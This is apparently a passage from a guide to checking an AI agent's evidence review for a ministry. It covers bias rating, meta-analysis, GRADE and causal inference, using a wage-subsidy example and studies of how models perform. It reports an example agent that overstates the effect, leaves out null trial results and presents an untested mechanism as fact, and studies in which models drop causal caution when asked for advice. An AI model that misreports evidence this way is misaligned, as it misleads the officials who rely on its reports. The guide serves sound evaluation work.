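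Models judge some types of bias less accurately than others. *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested automatically refined prompts with an older Cochrane tool on 100 trials. The best pair of models reached a kappa of about 0.60 on whether researchers had generated the random sequence properly, but only 0.11 on missing outcome data. A paper usually states how the researchers generated the sequence, whereas judging missing data requires working out why the data are missing and whether that matters.

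*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) found a similar pattern with a reporting checklist for observational medical studies. ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items but less on complex methodological ones.

Tests on studies without randomisation matter more for policy, and their results are no better. In a 2026 paper in a BMJ journal, Wang, Murad and Rajjo had Claude, Gemini and GPT each rate 171 such studies twice with ROBINS-I. They used only studies on which two human teams had agreed, and measured accuracy only where a model's two runs matched. Both choices should have made the task easier, but overall agreement with the human ratings was only 40% for Gemini and 23% for GPT.

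Getting the same rating twice is weak evidence that the rating is right. Claude gave the same rating in both runs 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the domain, but matched the human ratings only 14% to 69% of the time.

Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, gave GPT-5-mini passages from 128 studies of industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Two human reviewers had already picked out the relevant passages, so the model didn't have to find the evidence. It matched the reviewers' agreed risk-of-bias rating 64.5% of the time, was stricter 32.6% of the time and more lenient 2.9% of the time. Most differences were small, such as "probably low" instead of "low".

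The model did worse where bias was more likely. The reviewers rated 25 items (an item is one domain of one study) "probably high", and the model rated only 15 of those "high" or "probably high". Five repeated runs gave identical ratings for 62% of items, and taking the most common rating hardly improved accuracy.

People often disagree about bias too:

| Raters | Source | Same rating | Weighted kappa |
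|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o3 and the panel | Gandhi and colleagues | 46% | 0.23 |
| Authors of the meta-analyses and the panel | Gandhi and colleagues | 54% | 0.36 |
| Panel members with one another | Gandhi and colleagues | 70% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini and the agreed human rating | Adam and colleagues | 64.5% | 0.20 |
| Two human reviewers | Adam and colleagues | 81.2% | 0.14 |

The two teams weighted kappa differently, so only rows from the same source are comparable. In the environmental test, the two reviewers agreed with each other much more often than the model agreed with their final rating, yet their kappa was lower. Lopsided ratings caused this, since the reviewers had rated 924 of the 1,007 items "low".

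Other studies have found even less agreement between people using RoB 2. Gandhi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which experienced reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.16 on the overall verdict, and Nyrhi and colleagues give 0.15 to 0.20 as typical. A model's low kappa may therefore partly reflect unreliable human ratings. Newer models may do better than those tested, but no model can agree closely with raters who disagree with one another. A simpler tool might help, since *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT* reports a kappa of 0.49 between human reviewers using a shorter set of questions.

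Zhang and colleagues lacked a reliable human standard, so they tested their system on planted flaws. They wrote a short, invented environmental-policy study that supported all 11 items on their difference-in-differences checklist, then removed or rewrote one part at a time. Their system, which uses GPT-4o, found 8 of the 11 flaws (73%), while a keyword search found 2. The system gave no rating for the other three because its search step found no relevant passage. When the model received the full text for each item, it found all 11.

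Real papers were harder for the system, which gave no rating on about 40% of items across 26 economics papers. On five papers that two people had also rated, it gave harsher ratings than they did on 25 of the 33 items it completed.

If an agent rates bias, the judge should make sure it has the full paper and protocol, and ask it to quote the passage behind each domain rating. A person should check the ratings on missing data and confounding first. A correct rating helps only if the model uses it when drawing its conclusion, and models tested on MedEvidence, a benchmark based on medical reviews, did not discount weak studies enough.

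### Rating by design alone

Policy Atlas is an open-source tool for finding and summarising policy evidence, built by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. In an early version, a language model scored each document out of five stars against written criteria. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the developers dropped this score because the ratings were inconsistent, the model struggled with different types of document, and users often couldn't tell how the model had arrived at a rating.

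In the current version, GPT-5.2 reads the title and abstract and puts the document into a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion. Fixed rules then turn the category into a score, with systematic reviews and meta-analyses at the top. The rules also deduct points from causal studies with small samples. The hierarchy draws on medical hierarchies and the Maryland scale. Users can see the category and the model's reason for choosing it, so they can challenge a wrong category.

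GPT-5.2 chose the right category for 69 of 90 documents that people had labelled (76.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 84%). Its accuracy on new documents may be a little lower, because the developers chose this combination of model and prompt for doing best on the same 90 documents. How much the errors matter depends on which categories the model confuses. Mistaking a trial for a quasi-experiment (a study that estimates an effect without random assignment) has no effect because both get the same base score, but mistaking an opinion piece for a systematic review would matter a great deal.

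Even a perfect classifier would miss bias that comes from how researchers carried out a study. All 50 studies that Gandhi and colleagues examined were randomised trials, yet the panel rated 11 high-risk. A score based on design would be the same for all 50, apart from any deduction for size.

Suppose that Trial B had measured employment by telephone instead of through tax records, and had reached 90% of the subsidised group but only 70% of the control group. Among the people it reached, 53% of the subsidised group and 50% of the control group were in work, a gain of 3 points. People with jobs may be harder to reach by phone. If 60% of the missing controls were in work, the true rate in the control group was:

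0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 60% = 53%

If the missing subsidised people were like the ones who answered, the gain disappears. The abstract would probably still report a 3-point gain from a randomised trial, and Policy Atlas classifies documents from their abstracts.

A systematic review of weak studies is a bigger problem, because it gets the top score. A review that combined only before-and-after studies D, E and F would report an average gain of 10 points and still outrank Trial B. Policy Atlas also scores groups of similar policies, starting from the highest-scoring document in each group. It caps the group's score if the evidence is sparse, comes from a single study or relies on small samples, but none of these caps addresses bias in the studies in a review. One poor review could therefore make the evidence for wage subsidies look strong.

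The ranking of designs is also disputable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) found that claims based on instrumental variables were 18 percentage points less likely to reproduce than claims based on difference-in-differences, although instrumental-variable studies can score higher on the British version of the Maryland scale. Finance may differ from labour policy, and a result can reproduce and still be biased, but the finding is a reason not to treat one extra point on the scale as proof of a better study.

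Nesta acknowledges that meta-analyses should in principle rank above other systematic reviews, and that it also simplifies by giving trials and quasi-experiments the same score. It accepts some loss of precision because it thinks an overly complicated hierarchy would be harder for users to understand. It also keeps lower-ranked evidence visible, because a minister who wants to know how a scheme works in practice may learn more from interviews than from a trial.

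That trade-off is reasonable for a tool that has to sort large numbers of documents. It also means the model makes a judgement on which experts can agree. Three experts independently assessed 24 papers for Rovera and colleagues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.93 on identifying the design and 0.75 on assessing how well the researchers had applied it.

The loss is harder to accept when a single study could change the decision. The ministry can use design categories to choose which papers to read, then have two people independently rate the important ones with RoB 2 or ROBINS-I. For the wage subsidy, that means reading only three trials.

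## Checking how the studies were weighed and combined

The judge now knows which studies the agent found and how far to trust each one, but the agent's report may not explain how it combined them into one conclusion. Sometimes the wording reveals the method. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) point out in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, that authors who write "most studies found" are counting votes, perhaps without meaning to.

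### Counting votes

Vote counting means tallying the studies for and against a policy. The six wage-subsidy studies allow at least three tallies:

- All six studies found a gain.
- Three of the six found a statistically significant gain.
- None of the three trials found a statistically significant gain.

Each statement is accurate, but "six out of six" sounds like proof that subsidies work, "three out of six" like a mixed picture, and "none out of three" like proof that they fail. The tallies also omit the size of the gain and give a small study the same weight as a large one.

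McKenzie and Brennan class counting significant results as an unacceptable way to combine studies. Suppose a subsidy truly adds 2 points and researchers run 20 trials the size of Trial B. Only about three would find a significant gain, so someone counting significant results would report that the other 17 or so found no effect. Averaging the same 20 trials would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.9 points, which excludes zero.

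More trials make the problem worse. If the rule is that most trials must find a significant gain, this subsidy has about an 8% chance of passing with three trials and less than a 0.1% chance with 20.

### Weighting studies by their precision

Reviewers usually prefer a meta-analysis, which combines the estimates into a weighted average. The most common method gives precise studies more weight, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain:

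weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

pooled estimate = sum of (estimate × weight) ÷ sum of weights

standard error of the pooled estimate = 1 ÷ √(sum of weights)

Trial A has half the standard error of Trial B, so it gets four times the weight:

| Study | Estimate (points) | Standard error | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trial B | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
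| Trial C | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Before-and-after D | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Before-and-after E | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Before-and-after F | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All six | | | 4.5 | 32.25 |

Pooling all six studies gives 32.25 ÷ 4.5 = 7.2 points. Pooling the three trials gives 2.25 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5 points, which is lower than their simple average of 2 because the most precise trial had the smallest gain.

The last column of the next table divides the £3,000 cost of a subsidy by the gain:

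| Studies pooled | Average gain (points) | 95% confidence interval | Cost per extra young person in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 7.2 | 6.2 to 8.1 | About £42,000 |
| Three trials | 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.1 | £200,000 |
| Three before-and-after studies | 10.0 | 8.9 to 11.1 | £30,000 |

The ministry's threshold for "substantial" is 5 points, or £60,000 per extra young person in work. The whole interval is above 5 points when all six studies are combined, but below it when only the trials are included. The word "substantially" in the agent's report therefore depends on the before-and-after studies. Adding just study E to the three trials would raise the average to 5.3 points.

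This is possible because the formula doesn't account for bias. Study E has the same standard error as Trial A, so it gets the same weight, even though it has no comparison group. The three before-and-after studies together get two-thirds of the weight. Pooling them with the trials also breaks the ministry's rule on which studies count.

If a report gives a pooled figure, the judge should ask for the estimate, standard error and design of each study. With those, anyone can redo the calculation in a spreadsheet and see how the figure changes when the weaker studies are left out.

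### When studies disagree

When estimates differ by more than chance would explain, reviewers call the variation heterogeneity. To measure it, they can take each study's distance from the pooled average, square it, multiply it by the study's weight and add up the results. The total is known as Q. If only chance were at work, Q would be about one less than the number of studies. A statistic called I² then gives the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain. For the six studies:

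I² = (Q − 5) ÷ Q = (75.1 − 5) ÷ 75.1 ≈ 93%

As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues describe heterogeneity as "considerable" when I² is 75% or more, but they warn against relying on simple thresholds, particularly when there are few studies.

The next step is to look for the cause. I² is 0% both within the three trials and within the three before-and-after studies. Three studies are too few to show that the results in each group agree, but nearly all the variation is clearly between the two designs. Their averages differ by 8.5 points, with an interval of 6.5 to 10.5. An economic recovery that added 8 points to youth employment would explain almost all of the gap.

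Many reviewers respond to heterogeneity with a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average of those effects. People usually interpret a fixed-effect analysis, like the calculations above, as estimating one effect that all the studies share. For all six studies, the simplest standard method gives a random-effects average of 6.2 points, with an interval of 2.4 to 9.9.

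This doesn't remove the bias, although it looks more cautious. A random-effects average is correct only if the studies' biases cancel out, and Deeks and colleagues consider that unlikely. Here, a recovery would push all three before-and-after estimates upwards. The method also gives small studies relatively more weight, which increases the bias if those studies are more biased.

A prediction interval is also useful because it estimates the range of true effects that a similar new study might have. For these six studies, it runs from about −6 to 19 points. A ministry that saw this range would know that the studies' results differ widely, which the average alone doesn't show.

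Sometimes it is better not to pool studies. If one subsidy raised employment by 5 points and another lowered it by 5, their average of zero would describe neither. Pooling also makes little sense if the studies answer different questions, for instance if some compare a subsidy with no help and others compare it with job-search coaching. Deeks and colleagues note that mixing apples and oranges is fine if the question is about fruit. An average across subsidies, coaching and training might help a minister judge whether employment programmes work in general, but this ministry asked about one subsidy.

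The unit used to measure effects matters too. A policy that raises employment by a tenth adds 5 percentage points where half of young people have jobs, but only 2 where a fifth do. For this reason, Deeks and colleagues generally advise against pooling differences in percentage points, although the wage-subsidy example does so for simplicity. Reviewers often pool ratios instead, then convert the result into percentage points for a particular place.

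Excluding a study because its result looks odd is risky, since a reviewer can nearly always find some fault to justify the exclusion. The ministry's rule excludes studies D, E and F because of their design, and would exclude them even if they had found no gain.

### Combining results without an average

Policy studies often can't be pooled because they measure different things or leave out the necessary figures. One evaluation of a subsidy might report the share of people in work, another their earnings, and a third only that participants "worked more days". McKenzie and Brennan describe three acceptable alternatives, all of which give less information than a meta-analysis. The last column applies them to the three trials:

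| Method | What it needs | Question it answers | Result for the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the estimates | Estimates on a common scale | How large are the effects, and how much do they vary? | Median gain of 2 points, range 1 to 3 |
| Combine the p-values | The direction and exact p-value from each study | Did the policy work in at least one study? | Some evidence that it did (one-sided p ≈ 0.05) |
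| Count directions | Only whether each result was better or worse | Is there any evidence of an effect? | Three of three positive (p = 0.25) |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the policy had no effect. Counting how many studies found a gain and how many found a loss is a form of vote counting, but it is acceptable because it ignores significance, so a small study with a modest gain still counts as a gain. If a subsidy did nothing, each unbiased study would be as likely to find a gain as a loss, so three gains in three studies would not be surprising.

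Six heads in a row are more surprising (p = 0.03), so counting all six studies seems to provide evidence for the subsidy. But an economic recovery would make the three before-and-after studies more likely to show a gain, whether or not the subsidy worked. Even without that problem, directions and p-values can't support the word "substantially", because they don't measure the size of the gain.

Many reports describe the studies one after another instead of pooling them, which lets the author give some studies more prominence than others without justifying it. The reasons for not pooling very different studies are also reasons not to sum them up in a single sentence. McKenzie and Brennan tell reviewers to name the method they used instead of writing "narrative synthesis", and to show the results in a table. A table for the wage subsidy should group the studies by design and outcome, so that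 readers can see which designs and outcomes the large gains come from.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

The ministry still needs to judge how much to trust a pooled estimate. Cochrane and more than 100 other organisations do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates the certainty of the whole body of evidence on one outcome, so a subsidy could have high-certainty evidence on employment and low-certainty evidence on earnings.

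Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the steps. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating:

- Risk of bias, based on the ratings of the individual studies.
- Inconsistency, meaning differences between results that nobody can explain.
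- Indirectness, where the people, policy, comparison or outcome differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision, where the confidence interval is too wide to settle the question.
- Publication bias, if reviewers suspect it.

Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. Reviewers can raise the rating, mostly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is very large, more of the policy produces a larger effect, or the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

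The rating limits what the conclusion may claim. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017) gives its reviewers standard sentences that depend on both the certainty and the size of the effect. The definitions in this table follow training slides from Cochrane (2021), and the wording adapts the standard sentences to wage subsidies:

| Certainty | What it means | Wording for a gain that matters | Wording for a smaller gain |
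|---|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | The subsidy raises employment | The subsidy slightly raises employment |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | The subsidy probably raises employment | The subsidy probably slightly raises employment |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The subsidy may raise employment | The subsidy may slightly raise employment |
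| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | It is uncertain whether the subsidy raises employment | The same |

To apply this to the example, suppose that Trials A and C are at low risk of bias and that all six studies match the ministry's question. An analyst might rate the two groups of studies like this:

| | Three trials | Three before-and-after studies |
|---|---|---|
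| Starting level | High | Low |
| Risk of bias | No change. Trial B raises some concerns but has only a sixth of the weight | Lower, because there is no comparison group |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | No change |
| Imprecision | Lower by one level, because the interval includes zero | No change |
| Publication bias | No change | No change |
| Final rating | Moderate | Very low |

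The trials support the sentence "a wage subsidy probably slightly raises youth employment". A stricter analyst might lower the rating again because there are only three trials, and replace "probably" with "may". The ministry could conclude only that the effect is uncertain if it relied on the before-and-after studies alone.

Neither group of studies supports the agent's claim that "wage subsidies substantially raise youth employment", which would need both a large gain and high certainty. The agent took the large gain from the before-and-after studies but stated it with as much certainty as a set of good trials would allow. Judges should also look out for phrases like "six studies, including three randomised trials, show large gains", which make the same mistake.

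Certainty also depends on the exact claim. The trials leave some doubt about whether the subsidy works at all, because their interval includes zero. But the interval extends only to 3.1 points, and the ministry's threshold is 5, so there is much less doubt that the subsidy falls short. The spending decision depends on this second claim, and imprecision is no reason to lower its rating.

### Does GRADE undervalue policy evidence?

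Critics often complain that GRADE suits drugs better than policies. A government can't easily randomise a national minimum wage, so the best evidence on it will usually start at low certainty, and a minister may read "low" as a reason to do nothing. A crude before-and-after comparison and a careful regression discontinuity also start at the same level, although the second deserves much more trust.

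Schünemann and colleagues say that reviewers who assess non-randomised studies with ROBINS-I can start them at high certainty and then lower the rating for the biases they find. A strong study could stay at high, but reviewers should generally still take off two levels for confounding and selection, which gives the same rating as the old approach. Schünemann and colleagues found very few examples where a smaller reduction is appropriate.

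Raising the rating for a large effect doesn't help much either, because useful social policies rarely produce the relative effects greater than 2 that the guidance mentions. If half of young jobseekers would find work anyway, a subsidy would have to get all of them into work to double that rate.

A better defence of GRADE is that how certain the evidence is and whether to act on it are separate questions. "Low certainty" means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, not that the policy fails. A cheap policy that is easy to reverse can be worth trying on weak evidence.

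The complaint is still fair for well-designed studies without randomisation. If several difference-in-differences studies with convincing comparison regions had agreed with the wage-subsidy trials, a judge could reasonably rate them above "low" and write down why. But this wouldn't justify a higher rating for studies D, E and F.

### How well models weigh medical studies

The most direct test of whether models can do this work comes from medicine. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) built MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model receives the studies the reviewers used, as full texts where freely available and otherwise as abstracts. It must choose "higher", "lower", "no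 difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", and the correct answer is the one the reviewers reached.

Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models, including GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 4, Qwen3 and several models trained on medical texts. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones, and extra medical training didn't help. Five models also answered from memory, without the studies, and scored 14 to 30 percentage points lower, which shows that the models did use the studies.

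Accuracy was lower when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. It also fell when fewer of the individual studies supported the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every study supported that answer and 41% where none did. This comparison is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues also used DeepSeek V3 to decide which answer each study supported. Two clinicians who checked a sample of those decisions agreed with the model 74% of the time.

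A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone, because pooling increases precision. Three trials studied bystanders treating someone whose heart had stopped, and compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted by rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival. When reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with a confidence interval of 1% to 46%. A model asked to compare the two methods noted that all three trials had similar survival rates and answered "no difference". Like someone counting votes, it relied on the trials' separate results instead of the pooled estimate.

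The models also made the opposite mistake of accepting weak evidence. Another question was about a complication of HIV treatment. One study found no significant difference in risk, and another found a higher risk. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and the people diagnosing them knew which treatment each patient had received.

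Polzak and colleagues found that models were least accurate when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", and that they tended to give a more definite answer instead. They describe all the models as lacking scepticism towards low-quality findings. Instructing models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem. With those instructions, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

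People find these questions difficult too. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions using the same material as the models, spending about ten minutes per question. They averaged 72%, and the best scored 75%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lag behind experts, but 60 answers are too few to be sure. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' average would run from about 59% to 81%, which overlaps with DeepSeek V3's. The clinicians also spent far less time than the reviewers, who take an average of 67 weeks to complete a systematic review, so their scores are closer to what a ministry could expect from a busy analyst than from a Cochrane team.

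### Newer tests

MedEvidence tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and none from Anthropic or Google. Current models would probably score higher, so 62% is a poor estimate of what a ministry would get today. Newer tests can better show whether the same weaknesses persist.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from systematic reviews, where it beat the much weaker GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6%. Both models did worse at spotting discrepancies and classifying the quality of evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59% on the least-cited reviews to 79% on the most-cited ones, which suggests it partly relied on remembering well-known findings.

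*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. Supplying evidence improved the conclusions, but when the evidence was factually wrong, every model tested accepted it and wrote a coherent but false conclusion. A model that follows whatever it reads is at least using its sources, but someone else has to remove the bad ones.

Models' own certainty ratings deserve particular suspicion. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, to grade the evidence behind medical claims. The models' grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical method applied to the models' internal activity did better, although it relied largely on the wording of the claims.

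The models in this test were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and had only the claim, not the studies behind it. An agent that has read the studies could do better. Still, a judge who sees "high certainty" in a report should ask which of GRADE's five reasons the agent considered and what it decided about each.

### What medical tests can tell a ministry

MedEvidence is easier than policy work. Someone had already found the right studies, checked that they contained enough information to answer the question, and specified the comparison and outcome. Policy studies are also more likely to differ in their designs and the outcomes they measure. If models struggle to weigh the evidence in MedEvidence, a ministry should expect similar trouble when they weigh studies of wage subsidies. A high score would be less informative, because a model could compare drug trials well and still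 mishandle a mixture of trials and before-and-after studies.

The benchmark also does not score the size of effects. An answer of "higher" to the wage-subsidy question would get the same mark whether the model estimated a gain of 1.5 points or 7.2, though the ministry should fund the subsidy only if the gain is 7.2.

Some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are also debatable. If reviewers reported "no significant difference", the correct answer became "no difference". The three wage-subsidy trials could be labelled this way, although their pooled result is compatible with a gain of 3 points. A model that called the effect uncertain would then be marked wrong, even though many statisticians would prefer its answer.

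## Checking the step from evidence to cause and from one setting to another

Taken together, the three trials suggest that a wage subsidy probably raises youth employment slightly. The agent claimed much more. It wrote that subsidies work "substantially", explained how they work, implied that they lower unemployment in some regions, and advised the ministry to extend the scheme. The judge can ask four questions about these causal claims:

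1. What comparison identifies the effect?
2. Which rival explanations remain?
3. Did a study test the stated mechanism, or did the agent only describe it?
4. If a study found no statistically significant effect (a null result), did the agent report that?

A claim that survives all four may still not hold in the ministry's own country, which needs a separate check.

### The comparison behind each claim

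A comparison identifies an effect if it reveals that effect under assumptions someone can state and defend. Trial B compares people who won a lottery for the subsidy with people who lost, so it needs few assumptions. The agent's claim that "regions with subsidies have lower youth unemployment" comes from comparing regions that chose to pay subsidies with regions that didn't. It supports a causal conclusion only if both groups of regions would have had the same youth unemployment without the subsidies. That is hard to believe if richer regions can more easily afford subsidies.

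A difference-in-differences study would be better, provided that it showed similar earlier trends in both kinds of region and no other new policies. The checklist for these studies by Zhang and colleagues matches each assumption with the evidence a credible paper would report. Its other points include these, adapted to the subsidy:

| Assumption | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Employers did not react early | The date of the announcement as well as the start date |
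| Different start dates do not distort the result | A method that avoids using regions that already have the subsidy as the comparison |
| The method does not find effects where there are none | A placebo test, such as the same calculation with a pretend start date two years earlier |

Missing evidence doesn't prove an assumption false. A paper without a placebo test might well have passed one, so the judge should trust its result less but not conclude that the subsidy failed. The agent supplied none of this evidence for its regional claim, so it has shown only an association.

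Models can name a study's design and still misunderstand it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with real datasets, mostly from political science papers and textbooks. The model named the right type of design for 81% of the questions but got every detail right for only 38%. Some of its errors were about terminology, such as using the wrong technical name for the effect in 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions.

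Other errors were more serious. The model left out necessary control variables in 42 cases. In 24 questions about home visits to children, it treated the data as coming from a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment". When an agent calls a study randomised, the judge should therefore check whether the study's methods section describes random assignment.

### Rival explanations

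The judge should next list other possible explanations for each pattern. An economic recovery could explain nearly all of the gains in before-and-after studies D, E and F. Chance could explain the small gains in the trials. The regional pattern has several possible explanations. Wealth could make subsidies look better than they are, but governments may also introduce subsidies where unemployment is high, which would make subsidies look worse.

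A model sometimes infers a cause even when the data show no relationship. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality. In a typical example, 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 of 100 who didn't take it. Many people notice the 40 who took the pill and recovered, and conclude that it works.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 scenarios of this kind, each listing 20 to 100 patients. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini gave the correct answer of zero about a fifth of the time, Claude less than 5% of the time and GPT-4o mini never. Medical knowledge doesn't explain the high ratings, because invented treatments scored at least as high as real ones.

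The study had no human participants for comparison, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. A list of 100 patients is not enough to prove that an effect is exactly zero, so a rating of 5 would be defensible, but an average of 76 is much harder to defend. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in eight older models. Clinicians had judged 11 of 17 medical hypotheses to be supported and six unsupported. Most models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but none rejected more than three of the other six. The prompt probably contributed, because it told each model to imagine that it was "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". A ministry that asks an agent for evidence that subsidies work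 makes the same mistake unless it also asks for the best evidence that something else produced the result.

### Mechanisms

The agent wrote that subsidies "cut the cost of hiring, which drives small firms to take on inexperienced workers". A ministry that believed this might restrict the subsidy to small firms, so the judge should find out whether anyone tested the claim.

Suppose a trial found that the subsidy raised the share of jobseekers with an offer from a small firm by 6 percentage points, and the share in work by 3 points. These results would not prove that the subsidy raised employment through offers from small firms. All the extra workers could have gone to large firms, while the people with extra offers from small firms turned them down or would have found work anyway.

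Finding no change in offers wouldn't disprove the mechanism either. The subsidy might bring offers to some people, who then take the jobs, and prevent an equal number of others from getting one. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) shows more generally that if researchers randomised only the policy, its effect on an intermediate step can neither establish nor rule out that the policy works through that step.

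Researchers can still test the stronger claim that a policy works only through one step. If the subsidy works only through offers from small firms, it can't help anyone whose offers it leaves unchanged. If it also never causes anyone to lose an offer, it can't raise the share of people who have a job but no offer from a small firm. If that share rises from 40% to 42%, and chance doesn't explain the rise, the subsidy must have some effect by another route. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) develops such tests and estimates the minimum share of people whom a policy affects by another route.

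*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) proposes a related test, which would compare subsidised and unsubsidised people who had the same offers and similar backgrounds. If the offers account for the whole effect, and the data are good enough to separate the routes, the two groups should do equally well. If they don't, the test can't show which of those conditions failed.

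If none of the six wage-subsidy studies recorded who made the job offers, nobody has tested the agent's explanation. The agent could still include it as "one possible explanation", but shouldn't present it as a finding.

### Null results

None of the three trials found a statistically significant gain, and the agent didn't mention this. Writing that the trials "found no effect" would also have been wrong, because Trial B alone can't rule out a gain as large as 5 points. A fair report would include the confidence intervals.

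An agent may also adopt the favourable slant of a study's abstract. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) compared how models and human experts interpreted medical abstracts with and without spin. Spin affected most models' judgements more than the experts', for example on how important a study was.

After all four questions, the judge's notes on the agent's report might look like this:

| Agent's claim | Comparison | Rival explanations | What the evidence supports |
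|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies substantially raise youth employment | Lottery winners and losers in three trials, none in the other studies | Recovery for the large gains, chance for the small ones | Subsidies probably raise it slightly, though no single trial found a significant gain |
| Cheaper hiring drives small firms to take on inexperienced workers | None | The extra jobs may be at large firms | This is possible but untested |
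| Subsidies lower unemployment in the regions that have them | Regions that chose subsidies and regions that didn't | Wealth, other policies, or unemployment driving the choice | The two are associated |

### Causal caution under pressure to advise

The agent's final sentence, "so the ministry should extend the scheme", may owe something to the way the ministry asked. Causal caution means declining to state a causal conclusion when the evidence can't support one, and saying why. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models keep this caution when someone wants advice. The working paper, published in June, uses six scenarios about companies adopting AI. None of them justifies a causal conclusion:

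| What the data showed | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Report-writing time fell by 40% after AI adoption | The firm improved its workflows at the same time |
| Labour costs were 15% lower at firms that used AI | Firms that adopt AI differ in size and industry |
| Teams that used AI made more accurate investment decisions | "Accuracy" is hard to measure, and better teams may choose AI |
| A think tank that used AI produced more reports | Its culture and staff may explain the output |
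| Firms that used AI agents held fewer meetings | They may have adopted AI in order to cut meetings |
| Managers decided faster after AI adoption | There was no control group, and other things changed over time |

Each scenario had two versions with the same statistics. In the academic version, the model had to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the advisory version, it had to say what management should do, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Okumura gave both versions of all six scenarios to four models, ten times each, for a total of 480 trials.

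Claude Opus 4.7 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 0 if it treated the correlation as causal, and 1 if it gave only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully". It scored 2 if it named a specific alternative explanation, and 3 if it explicitly discussed what would have happened otherwise, the effect of intervening, or the need for a control group. Answers that scored 2 or 3 counted as cautious.

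In a second experiment, Okumura ran the advisory prompts again and followed each answer with one request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The percentages of cautious answers were:

| Model | Academic version | Advisory version | Advisory, second experiment | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 18% | 93% |
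| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 17% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 7% | 73% |

The request restored caution in 71% to 100% of the answers that had lacked it, depending on the model. The models could evidently identify the problems but usually didn't mention them when giving advice.

One scenario produced nearly all the cautious answers in the advisory versions. The prompt about report-writing time asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of the 40 answers were cautious. The other five prompts asked for something like a proposal or a persuasive explanation, and only 1 of their 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results. Only one scenario used the open question, so the cause could be something else about that scenario.

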